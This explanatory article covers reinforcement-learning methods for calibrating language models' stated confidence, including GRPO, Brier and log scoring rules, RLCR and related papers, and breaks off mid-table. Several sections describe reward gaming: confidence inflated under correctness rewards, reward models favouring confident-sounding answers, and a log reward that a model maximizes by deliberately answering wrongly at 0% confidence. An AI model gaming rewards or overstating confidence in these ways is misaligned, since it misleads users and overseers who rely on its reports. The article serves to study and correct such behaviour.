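# Training language models on calibration and confidence rewards, and how those rewards are gamed

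## Stated confidence, and why ordinary reinforcement learning inflates it

A large language model can state how likely its answer is to be right. Asked for the boiling point of a solvent, it may give a temperature and add "Confidence: 80%". That number is its stated confidence, which many papers call "verbalized confidence". People use these numbers to decide which answers to check, so they need them to correlate with how often the model is right.

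Since about 2024, researchers have used reinforcement learning to try to improve models' stated confidence. They have a model answer questions, score the results, and adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. But a model can often score well without getting better at estimating its own reliability. To show how, this section begins with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the score ignores confidence.

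### How reinforcement learning compares answers

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and continues from there, so asking the same question ten times can produce several different answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a model as mapping a prompt to a probability distribution over whole outputs, and training on average reward can concentrate much of that probability on a single output.

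In standard reinforcement learning on mathematics and factual questions, a grader (a string match, a mathematics checker or another model) compares each sampled answer with a reference answer. The correctness reward is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Most of the work on confidence training uses an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to one question and takes their average reward as the baseline. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give the usual formula for the advantage of answer *i*:

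A_i = (r_i − m) / σ

Here r_i is the reward of the answer, m the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation. Suppose a model samples eight answers and two are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

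### Calibration is not discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 70% of the answers it marks 70% are right. It has good discrimination when it gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A small example shows that these properties are separate. Suppose three models give the same ten answers, six right and four wrong, but attach different confidences to them.

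| Answer | Grade | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | right | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | right | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
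| **AUROC** | | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A perfect score is zero. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

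Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 60% confidence and six in ten are right, but its numbers don't help a reader pick out the four wrong answers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives a simpler example: a system that guesses at random between two options and always gives 50% confidence has a perfect ECE. Model B is just as well calibrated as Model A, and its numbers partly separate right answers from wrong ones. Model C gives every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one, but it is far too confident in the wrong ones. Reading its 85% as 0% and its 95% as 100% would fix this. Relabelling can't make Model A's numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the same confidence.

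### What a correctness reward pays for

A correctness reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, which is more than it would get for abstaining. The same is true for any chance above zero, so the best policy under this reward is always to answer.

GRPO turns this into steady pressure. Imagine ten samples, nine of which say "I don't know" while the tenth guesses and happens to be right. The guess gets an advantage of +3 and each abstention −0.33. If the guess misses, all ten earn zero and nothing changes. An abstention can never come out above the group's average. (Most benchmarks score the same way, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, following an argument of Kalai and colleagues.)

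The correctness reward does not depend on the stated confidence either. A wrong answer earns zero whether the model states 99% or 10%. The lack of a penalty explains why stated confidence is not kept down, but it does not fully explain why it should rise. Explaining the rise requires measurements.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a correctness reward on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They asked the model for its confidence only at test time. On the training task, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and calibration improved, with ECE falling from 0.53 to 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% to 53.9%) and calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.40 to 0.46. By this measure, Puri's remark in MIT EECS's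 *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration fits the unfamiliar datasets but not the training task.

Estimating the model's average confidence reconciles the two results. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so ECE plus accuracy gives the average confidence. On both sets of tasks that sum is about 93% before training and about 100% after. The trained model's AUROC of 0.50 also fits a model that states close to 100% confidence for every answer. On this reading, stated confidence rose on both sets of tasks, and the gain in accuracy hid the rise on the training task.

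Ma and colleagues found a similar drift when they trained another open model, Qwen3-8B, with GRPO and tested it on competition mathematics. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also measured calibration error using only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, so that improvements in other bins could not offset overconfidence. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

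Their theoretical explanation is weaker than their measurement. They state that, unless something in the training rewards variety, any optimum of the correctness reward puts all probability on a single correct response. They prove only that this is one optimum. A model that spreads its probability over many correct responses earns the same reward. Since the reward allows collapse onto one output but doesn't require it, the observed rise in confidence is probably partly due to how the training proceeds.

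After reinforcement learning, a model's token probabilities still carry some information about reliability, even where its written confidence barely varies. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how concentrated those probabilities are. In a model trained with GRPO, this signal was worse than chance before the reasoning began. Its average AUROC for telling solvable problems from unsolvable ones was 0.32, against 0.59 for the starting model. Once the reasoning was complete, the signal worked well. A majority vote among only the most confident tenth of the solutions got 62.8% of problems right, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter *lowered* the accuracy of a model trained by imitating correct solutions, from 59.8% to 54.4%.

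### Early work, and the effect of human preferences

Stated confidence predates this kind of training. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) attached a probability to each answer to a set of arithmetic questions. In one of their prompts, the correct sum 877 + 47 = 924 is labelled 59%, and a correct rounding of 57,368 to 57,400 only 19%, because the targets were estimated chances of success, not whether that answer was correct. When they tried words in place of numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" did very slightly better than an ordered scale from "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that a confidence label gets its meaning from training.

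Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question before proposing one. This worked, and the ability partly carried over to new tasks, though the predictions were less well calibrated there.

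The most widely used chat models also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was already in use when those two papers appeared. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the finding that RLHF damages calibration even when accuracy improves. The report gives an average score on multiple-choice exams of 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so accuracy barely changed.

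Tian and colleagues found that using a chat model's stated confidence can partly avoid the damage from RLHF. They compared stated confidence with the share of ten samples that gave the same answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 with stated confidence and 0.078 with sampled frequencies. Asking for several guesses before the probabilities often helped further. None of this involved training, but the benefit was less consistent for the open model Llama-2-70B-Chat.

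Stated numbers can beat the sampled frequencies and still be inflated. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, traced one source of inflation to the reward models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set in which each question has a preferred and a rejected response, and added a confidence line to each: a random score from 7 to 10 for high confidence, or from 0 to 3 for low. In the cleanest comparison, the two responses were identical except for the score. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when people had rejected the response. The preference weakened but persisted when the researchers removed the instruction that explained the confidence scale.

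Evidence that this bias reaches the language model is mixed, although Leng and colleagues say that standard RLHF worsens calibration. For direct answers by Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, ECE fell from 0.2075 before RLHF to 0.1729 after it. Another run is more informative because it added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, so the biased reward model actually scored confidence lines. In that run, ECE rose to 0.2222 and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

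They tried two repairs. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The other strips the confidence line, scores the bare response, and adds a bonus:

bonus = 2 × (r − average r) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the response alone, and s is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1. High confidence increases the reward when the response scores above the running average, and low confidence increases it when the response scores below. This reduced ECE on CommonsenseQA to 0.0457, but AUROC stayed at 0.58, the same as under standard RLHF. The stated confidences moved closer to the average success rate but were hardly more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Because the bonus is linear in s, the report that earns the most reward is always 0 or 1, even when an honest one would be 0.7.

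### Remedies, and what it means to game them

Later remedies are of three kinds. Scoring rules add a term to the reward that compares the model's stated confidence with whether its answer was correct. Damani and colleagues use the squared difference between the two, which cut ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03. Abstention rewards score "I don't know" above a wrong answer. Agreement signals use the consistency of a model's repeated samples as evidence of certainty, and can work without reference answers.

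A model games a calibration or confidence reward when it scores well without having the property the designers wanted. "Gaming" here doesn't imply intent, since training strengthens whatever scored well. Quite different faults can produce this result.

A confidence reward can be flawed in that the model maximizes it by behaving badly. Suppose a model receives 1 for a right answer, plus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual outcome, right or wrong. On a question it can solve half the time, an honest attempt at 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. Deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence scores exactly 0. Because the model would score higher by failing on purpose, Damani and colleagues exclude the logarithmic score from their method. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) treats the problem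 more generally. It describes a reward as two functions of stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong, and gives conditions under which the pair encourages both accuracy and calibration.

Even when a reward has the right optimum, the optimiser can fail to reach it. GRPO can only compare answers that the model samples. If a model writes 95% after nearly every answer, its groups contain almost no answers marked 40%, so training has little opportunity to reinforce 40% where it would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this narrow initial range of confidences as an obstacle and widens it before reinforcement learning begins. Better exploration helps when the optimum is right, but with a bad optimum it would only lead the model to the bad behaviour sooner.

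The remaining problem is the grader. The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested were supposed to measure the quality of a response, but they partly measured how confident it sounded. Exact string matching has a milder form of this problem because it marks too many correct answers wrong. For that reason, Tian and colleagues had a language model judge whether two answers meant the same thing, whereas Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match. A model trained with exact matching learns, at best, the probability that its wording will match the reference.

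## How a scoring rule makes the true probability the best report

Confidence is hard to train because a grader can check whether an answer was right, but nobody can observe how likely it was to be right. Lin, Hilton and Evans used estimated success rates as targets, but a proper scoring rule doesn't need these estimates. It scores the stated confidence against each outcome so that stating the true probability gives the best average score.

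Let p be the true probability that an answer is right, and q the confidence the model states. A scoring rule assigns a loss to each combination of report and outcome, so the expected loss is

p × (loss at q if right) + (1 − p) × (loss at q if wrong)

The rule is proper if reporting q = p gives the lowest expected loss for every p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. A reward for correctness alone is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores confidence and so gives every report the same expected score. Both definitions take the answer as fixed, so the model chooses only its report and cannot give a wrong answer on purpose.

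### The Brier and log scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950 as a way to check forecasts, is the squared difference between q and the outcome, with right counting as 1 and wrong as 0. Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every report q. It remains even when the model reports the true probability, because an answer with a 70% chance of being right will sometimes be wrong. Reporting q instead of p therefore adds exactly (q − p)² to the expected penalty, an amount that is zero only when q = p.

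The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). It is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above, so the loss falls until q reaches p and then rises. Subtracting the loss at q = p gives the cost of misreporting:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

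Statisticians know this quantity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.

Suppose p is 0.7 and the model states 90%. Its expected Brier loss is 0.25, compared with 0.21 if it states 70%. Its expected log loss is 0.765, compared with 0.611. The table gives the expected loss for several reports when p is 0.7. It also includes absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule.

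| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 70% | **0.210** | **0.611** | 0.420 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 | 0.340 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.304 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite | **0.300** |

The two proper rules have the same best report but penalize bad reports very differently. A Brier loss cannot exceed 1, while a single wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite. The log score penalizes extreme reports heavily, whether they are too high or too low. If p were 0.3, stating 10% would add the same 0.154 to the expected loss, while stating 50% would add only about 0.082.

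### Absolute error rewards rounding

Replacing the squared distance in the Brier score with the plain distance between confidence and outcome removes the incentive to report the true probability. The expected penalty is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so, as with the linear bonus of Leng and colleagues, the best report is always an extreme, 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. A model with a 70% chance of being right would do best to report 100% confidence.

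Sahoo (2026) sketches a penalty of exactly this form in an appendix to *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. The paper's main experiment rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and ECE went from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within the noise. As a possible safeguard against inflated confidence, Sahoo suggests an extra reward equal to minus the absolute difference between the probability the model assigns to its chosen option and that option's correctness (1 if correct, 0 if not). Sahoo notes that this requires known answers. But even with perfect labels, the penalty would push a model with a 70% chance of being right towards assigning 100% to its choice. Sahoo did not train a model with this penalty, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

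The problem comes from measuring absolute error against a single right-or-wrong outcome. The report that minimises expected absolute error is the median of the target, and the median of a single outcome is 0 or 1. According to Tan and colleagues in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Ma and colleagues instead compare confidence with a smoothed measure of accuracy, but their method is still improper. Smoothing should reduce the error. For example, if the target were the share of right answers among eight samples, its median at p = 0.7 would be 0.75, compared with 1 for a single outcome.

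### Why a constant report loses

A proper rule also rewards a model for telling its good answers from its bad ones. If half of the questions are easy for a model, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, a model that always states 50% has an ECE of zero, because half its answers are right. Its Brier loss is 0.25. A model that states 90% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones also has zero ECE, but its Brier loss is only 0.09. The gap of 0.16 is the average of (q − p)² for the constant report, which is off by 0.4 on every question. The log losses are 0.693 and 0.325, respectively.

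This is why ECE makes a poor training target. Sahoo also suggests limiting how far the trained model's ECE can rise above the original model's. A model could stay within that limit by reporting its average success rate as its confidence in every answer.

A single Brier number mixes the two properties, though. In the previous section's ten-answer example, Model A has a Brier loss of 0.24, Model B 0.20 and Model C 0.29. Model C comes last despite its perfect ranking, because the penalty for its overconfidence outweighs the benefit of that ranking.

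*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) defines the true probability as the likelihood that an answer is correct given the model's internal knowledge. If the model could not tell the easy questions from the hard ones, each answer would have a 50% chance of being correct as far as it could know, and 50% would be the honest report. The rule therefore rewards the model for giving different answers different confidences only where it has information to support the difference.

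### Proper rules that lean one way

Brier and log are two members of a large family. In Tan and colleagues' two-function description, let f be the reward for a right answer and g the reward for a wrong one. The honest report is best at every p only if p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 at every p, so choosing one function determines the other up to a constant. Under any such rule, higher confidence can never lower the reward for a right answer or raise it for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues cite Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007) for an explanation of this.

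One can restate their result as a choice of weights. Pick any function v(t) that is never negative, where t runs over the confidence levels from 0 to 1. The cost of stating q when the truth is p is then

the integral, from p to q, of (t − p) v(t) dt

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score's (q − p)². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the log score, which explains its severity near 0 and 1. Zero weight everywhere gives the correctness reward. (Closely related weights describe a mixture of thresholds for answering or abstaining.)

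Overstating p by a given amount loses less expected reward than understating it by the same amount if v falls as t rises, and more if v rises. Tan and colleagues use this to build a spectrum of rewards. Their "Overconfidence-k" rewards use weights proportional to 1/(1 + kt), and their "Underconfidence-k" rewards use weights proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − t)). The correctness reward is at one end of the spectrum, the Brier-based reward is in the middle, and a hybrid that gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one is at the other end. The expected reward lost to a 20-point error in each direction, again with p at 0.7, is as follows.

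| Reward | Cost of stating 50% | Cost of stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.049 | 0.081 |
| Brier–log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

All of these are proper, so a model that optimised any of them perfectly would state 70%, except under the correctness reward, which is the same whatever confidence the model states. The lean can matter only when training falls short of that. If a model is free to choose its report and its chance of being correct is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, its expected reward is the same as if the chance were 0.7, so 0.7 remains the best report under every strictly proper rule. Tan and colleagues' suggestion that this kind of uncertainty gives the model a reason to err on the side with the smaller penalty therefore can't be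 right. Noise is a better explanation, because a model that samples its confidence will scatter around its target, and moving the target towards the side with the smaller penalty then reduces the average loss.

Tan and colleagues tested the spectrum by training three small models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B, to give answers and confidences. On BigMath, a mathematics set, Qwen2.5-3B was most overconfident after training on correctness alone and slightly less so with Overconfidence-1000. It was well calibrated with the Brier-based reward and the hybrid. Overconfidence also tended to shrink along the spectrum on the other datasets and models. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath-103K, a harder mathematics set, which they attribute to a high rate of badly formatted outputs.

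These results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of the lean, because the total size of the penalty changes along with its direction. The penalties under Overconfidence-1000 are about a tenth to a seventh of the Brier penalties, so a model that starts out overconfident might stay that way because so little reward depends on its confidence. The hybrid's heavier penalties may also reduce accuracy. On the easier DeepMath problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 33% right after training with the hybrid, compared with 51% with the Brier-based reward.

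### Scoring every confidence level at once

Since a proper rule needs only the answer's grade, one can use it to train confidence alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did this without reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:". Li and colleagues then take its probabilities for the next token being each number from 0 to 100, rescale them so that they sum to 1, and compute

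loss = Σ wᵢ (y − i/100)²

where wᵢ is the rescaled probability of writing the number i, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. They call this the tokenised Brier score. It is the Brier loss the model would get on average if it sampled its confidence many times. Say the answer is wrong and the model has a 60% chance of writing 90 and a 40% chance of writing 20. The loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.50, and training lowers it by shifting probability from 90 to 20 and to other low numbers.

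The proof that the loss is proper has two steps. First, the expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of the individual numbers, so putting all the weight on the best number minimises it. Second, the Brier loss (q − p)² is symmetric around p, so the best number is the one nearest to p. If the true probability is 0.667, the model minimises its expected loss by writing 67 every time.

Every answer in this set-up trains all 101 levels, whereas reinforcement learning trains only the levels the model samples. This only partly helps, because the gradient for each level is proportional to its current probability, so the probability of a number the model almost never writes still changes slowly.

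Li and colleagues trained for four minutes on four GPUs, using 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each. Two of the three models used a coarser scale of 0 to 9. The table compares ECE on HotpotQA with averages over HotpotQA and four other datasets, which cover school mathematics, trivia, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | Average ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
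| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.28 → 0.11 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.62 → 0.69 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

The proof guarantees that the loss has the right optimum, but training can stop well short of it, as it did for Qwen. After training, Qwen answered 29% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and its ECE of 0.42 is what one would see if its confidence still averaged about 71%. Li and colleagues note that data, architecture and the course of optimisation all affect whether a proper loss yields a calibrated model.

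Part of what the models learned was specific to the training questions. Training Llama on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, gave it a better ECE on GSM8K than training it on HotpotQA did (0.08 against 0.13), but a worse ECE on HotpotQA (0.23 against 0.04). Asking for the confidence before the answer instead of after it raised average ECE from 0.11 to 0.18, which suggests that the model draws on the answer it has just written when it states its confidence.

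In a separate run, Li and colleagues trained the Llama model to estimate whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Its average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Its AUROC was only slightly better, at 0.63 compared with 0.59.

Training only the confidence still changed the answers somewhat, because the same network produces both. Llama's accuracy fell from 36% to 33% on HotpotQA, and Ministral's fell from 68% to 62% on the implicit-reasoning set, though Ministral improved on questions about common misconceptions.

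### A clipped log reward on fixed answers

Bani-Harouni and colleagues separated the answer from the confidence more strictly. Their model first writes an answer, which becomes part of its input. It then writes a whole number from 0 to 10 as its confidence, and training applies only to the tokens of that number. The reward is ln q if the answer was right and ln(1 − q) if it was wrong, which is the log score with its sign reversed. They trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that preceded GRPO.

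A confidence of 0 or 10 could produce the logarithm of zero, so they clip q to between a small constant ε and 1 − ε, which keeps the reward finite. Tan and colleagues trace a similar device, a "truncated logarithmic scoring system", to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. Clipping also affects when a model should claim certainty. If ε were 0.001, stating 10 would beat stating 9 only when the chance of being right exceeded about 98%. Under the Brier score, the threshold would be 95%, halfway between the two levels. On a coarse scale, then, the number nearest p doesn't always earn the best expected log score, although Tan and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of the two numbers on either side of p.

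The main experiment used Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA and counted an answer as right if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer. ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63%, as expected when the reward can't affect the answers. Before training, the model mostly gave confidence scores of 8 or higher; afterwards, its scores covered a much wider range. The two repairs by Leng and colleagues, described in the previous section, did far worse in the same comparison, with ECEs of 0.33 and 0.36.

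A stronger competitor was a probe, a small separate classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. Its ECE was slightly lower, at 0.019, and its AUROC was 0.82. The probe's success shows that the activations already contained information about whether the answer was right. Training on the log reward taught the model to express that information in words. On this dataset, the trained model also ranked its answers somewhat better than the probe did.

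The method improved every other model they tried, but less evenly. Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.91 but still had an ECE of 0.15, and Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.89 with an ECE of 0.13. An eleven-point scale can't explain errors of that size, because the best available number is always within 0.1 of the true probability. Training must have stopped short of the optimum, as it did for Qwen in Li and colleagues' experiments. On QAMPARI, where each question has several answers and the model rates each one, Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but its AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69.

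Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested the TriviaQA-trained model on two multiple-choice sets it had not seen. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64 while ECE barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. They take this as a sign that ECE reveals little about discrimination. The error on CommonsenseQA also seems to have changed direction. The trained model got 72% of the questions right, so if its 0.29 error were all overconfidence, its average confidence would have to be 101%. It was therefore underconfident on at least some answers.

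## What training on answer and confidence together achieved

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), gives a model a reward for correctness minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. In theory, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The experiments tested how close training comes to this behavior.

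Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, then an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. They used GRPO to compare 32 responses to each question. They left division by the standard deviation out of the advantage formula because they thought this might help the model learn from badly miscalibrated examples.

### HotpotQA with missing paragraphs

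Each HotpotQA question comes with a set of paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Damani and colleagues removed both from a third of the training questions and one from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. Their main test used 1,000 new questions with both paragraphs included.

One alternative to RLCR is to train a model on correctness alone and get the confidence some other way. The simplest way is to ask the model for it. Two classifiers were also trained to predict whether the model's answers were right, one on the log score and one on the Brier score. Each classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, so this option takes a lot of compute. A probe takes less, and so does averaging the probability of the answer's tokens. In the table, the first number in each cell is for HotpotQA and the second is the average over six unfamiliar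 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.40 |
| Correctness only, stated confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Correctness only, log classifier | same | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.24 |
| Correctness only, Brier classifier | same | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.22 / 0.32 | 0.09 / 0.33 |
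| Correctness only, probe | same | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 0.10 / 0.38 |
| Correctness only, token probability | same | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.21 |

RLCR achieved its low ECE on HotpotQA with little or no loss of accuracy, since the difference of 0.9 points is well within the margin of error of about three points. The model trained on correctness alone gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, while the RLCR model used the whole range and placed many answers between 40% and 80%. RLCR improved the ranking of answers by confidence less than it improved calibration. When a wrong answer is compared with a right one, the wrong one still has the higher confidence about three times in ten.

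On 500 new questions that had paragraphs missing, as the training questions did, the RLCR model reached an AUROC of 0.80 and an ECE of 0.08. A missing paragraph is probably easier for the model to detect than a mistake in its own reasoning.

### Unfamiliar questions

The average ECE of 0.21 on the unfamiliar datasets is less than half that of the model trained on correctness alone, but it is still large. ECE also varies widely between datasets. SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500 and GSM8K are mathematics sets.

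| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, correctness only | ECE, Brier classifier | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model trained on correctness alone looks far better calibrated than the RLCR model. Its stated confidence is between 85% and 100% on every dataset, and its accuracy on this one happens to be 91%. But its AUROC is only 0.50, compared with 0.73 for the RLCR model.

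The Brier classifier's good result on SimpleQA seems to be the same kind of accident in reverse. If it was underconfident throughout on TriviaQA and GSM8K, its average score was about 25% on TriviaQA and 17% on GSM8K, while the model it was judging got 62% and 80% right. A classifier that gives low scores to anything unfamiliar will do well on a dataset where seven answers in eight are wrong. The Brier classifier ranked SimpleQA answers no better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.60 for both.

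A similar estimate, with the ECE added to accuracy on SimpleQA and subtracted elsewhere, puts RLCR's average confidence at about 46% on SimpleQA, 61% on CommonsenseQA and 66% on GSM8K. Its confidence rises with its accuracy, but not nearly enough, since accuracy ranges from 12% to 91%. The model got 44% right on new questions of the kind it trained on, so it may have carried over some of that success rate as a default.

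One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (Annick Bricaud). The model trained on correctness alone gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model also gave a wrong name, but with 25% confidence, and its analysis mentioned that the person was not well known in oceanography. RLCR didn't stop the model from guessing, but the low confidence and stated doubt made the guess easier to recognise.

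### Mathematics, and a warm-up that misplaced answers

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems from Big-Math, all with numerical answers because errors by the checker can destabilise training. On three mathematics sets, RLCR averaged 72.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for training on correctness alone. The two classifiers were better than RLCR at telling right answers from wrong ones on these sets, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On five datasets outside mathematics, RLCR was ahead, with 0.60 against 0.57 for the better classifier.

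The written analyses were often generic. In one problem, five friends watch films in overlapping groups, and the model has to count the different films. It did not subtract some of the overlaps and answered 71 instead of 63. In its analysis, the model missed this error, cited an ambiguity in the wording instead, and gave 60% confidence in its answer.

To get more specific analyses, Damani and colleagues added a warm-up before reinforcement learning. They took 500 of the untrained model's solutions, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write a critique of each, and trained the model to imitate the result. AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78 and ECE fell to 0.08. Outside mathematics, ECE improved from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

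The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote a seemingly random number in the answer field. The researchers found this by reading its outputs, after first suspecting that the warm-up had made it forget things. An added instruction not to write such numbers when a question had nothing to do with mathematics brought accuracy back to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21, so the variant lost some of its lead in calibration.

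### Separating the reward from the written analysis

RLCR alters the reward and also has the model write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues tested the HotpotQA models with and without this written analysis.

| Reward in training | Analysis at test time | Tokens, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | no | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only | yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
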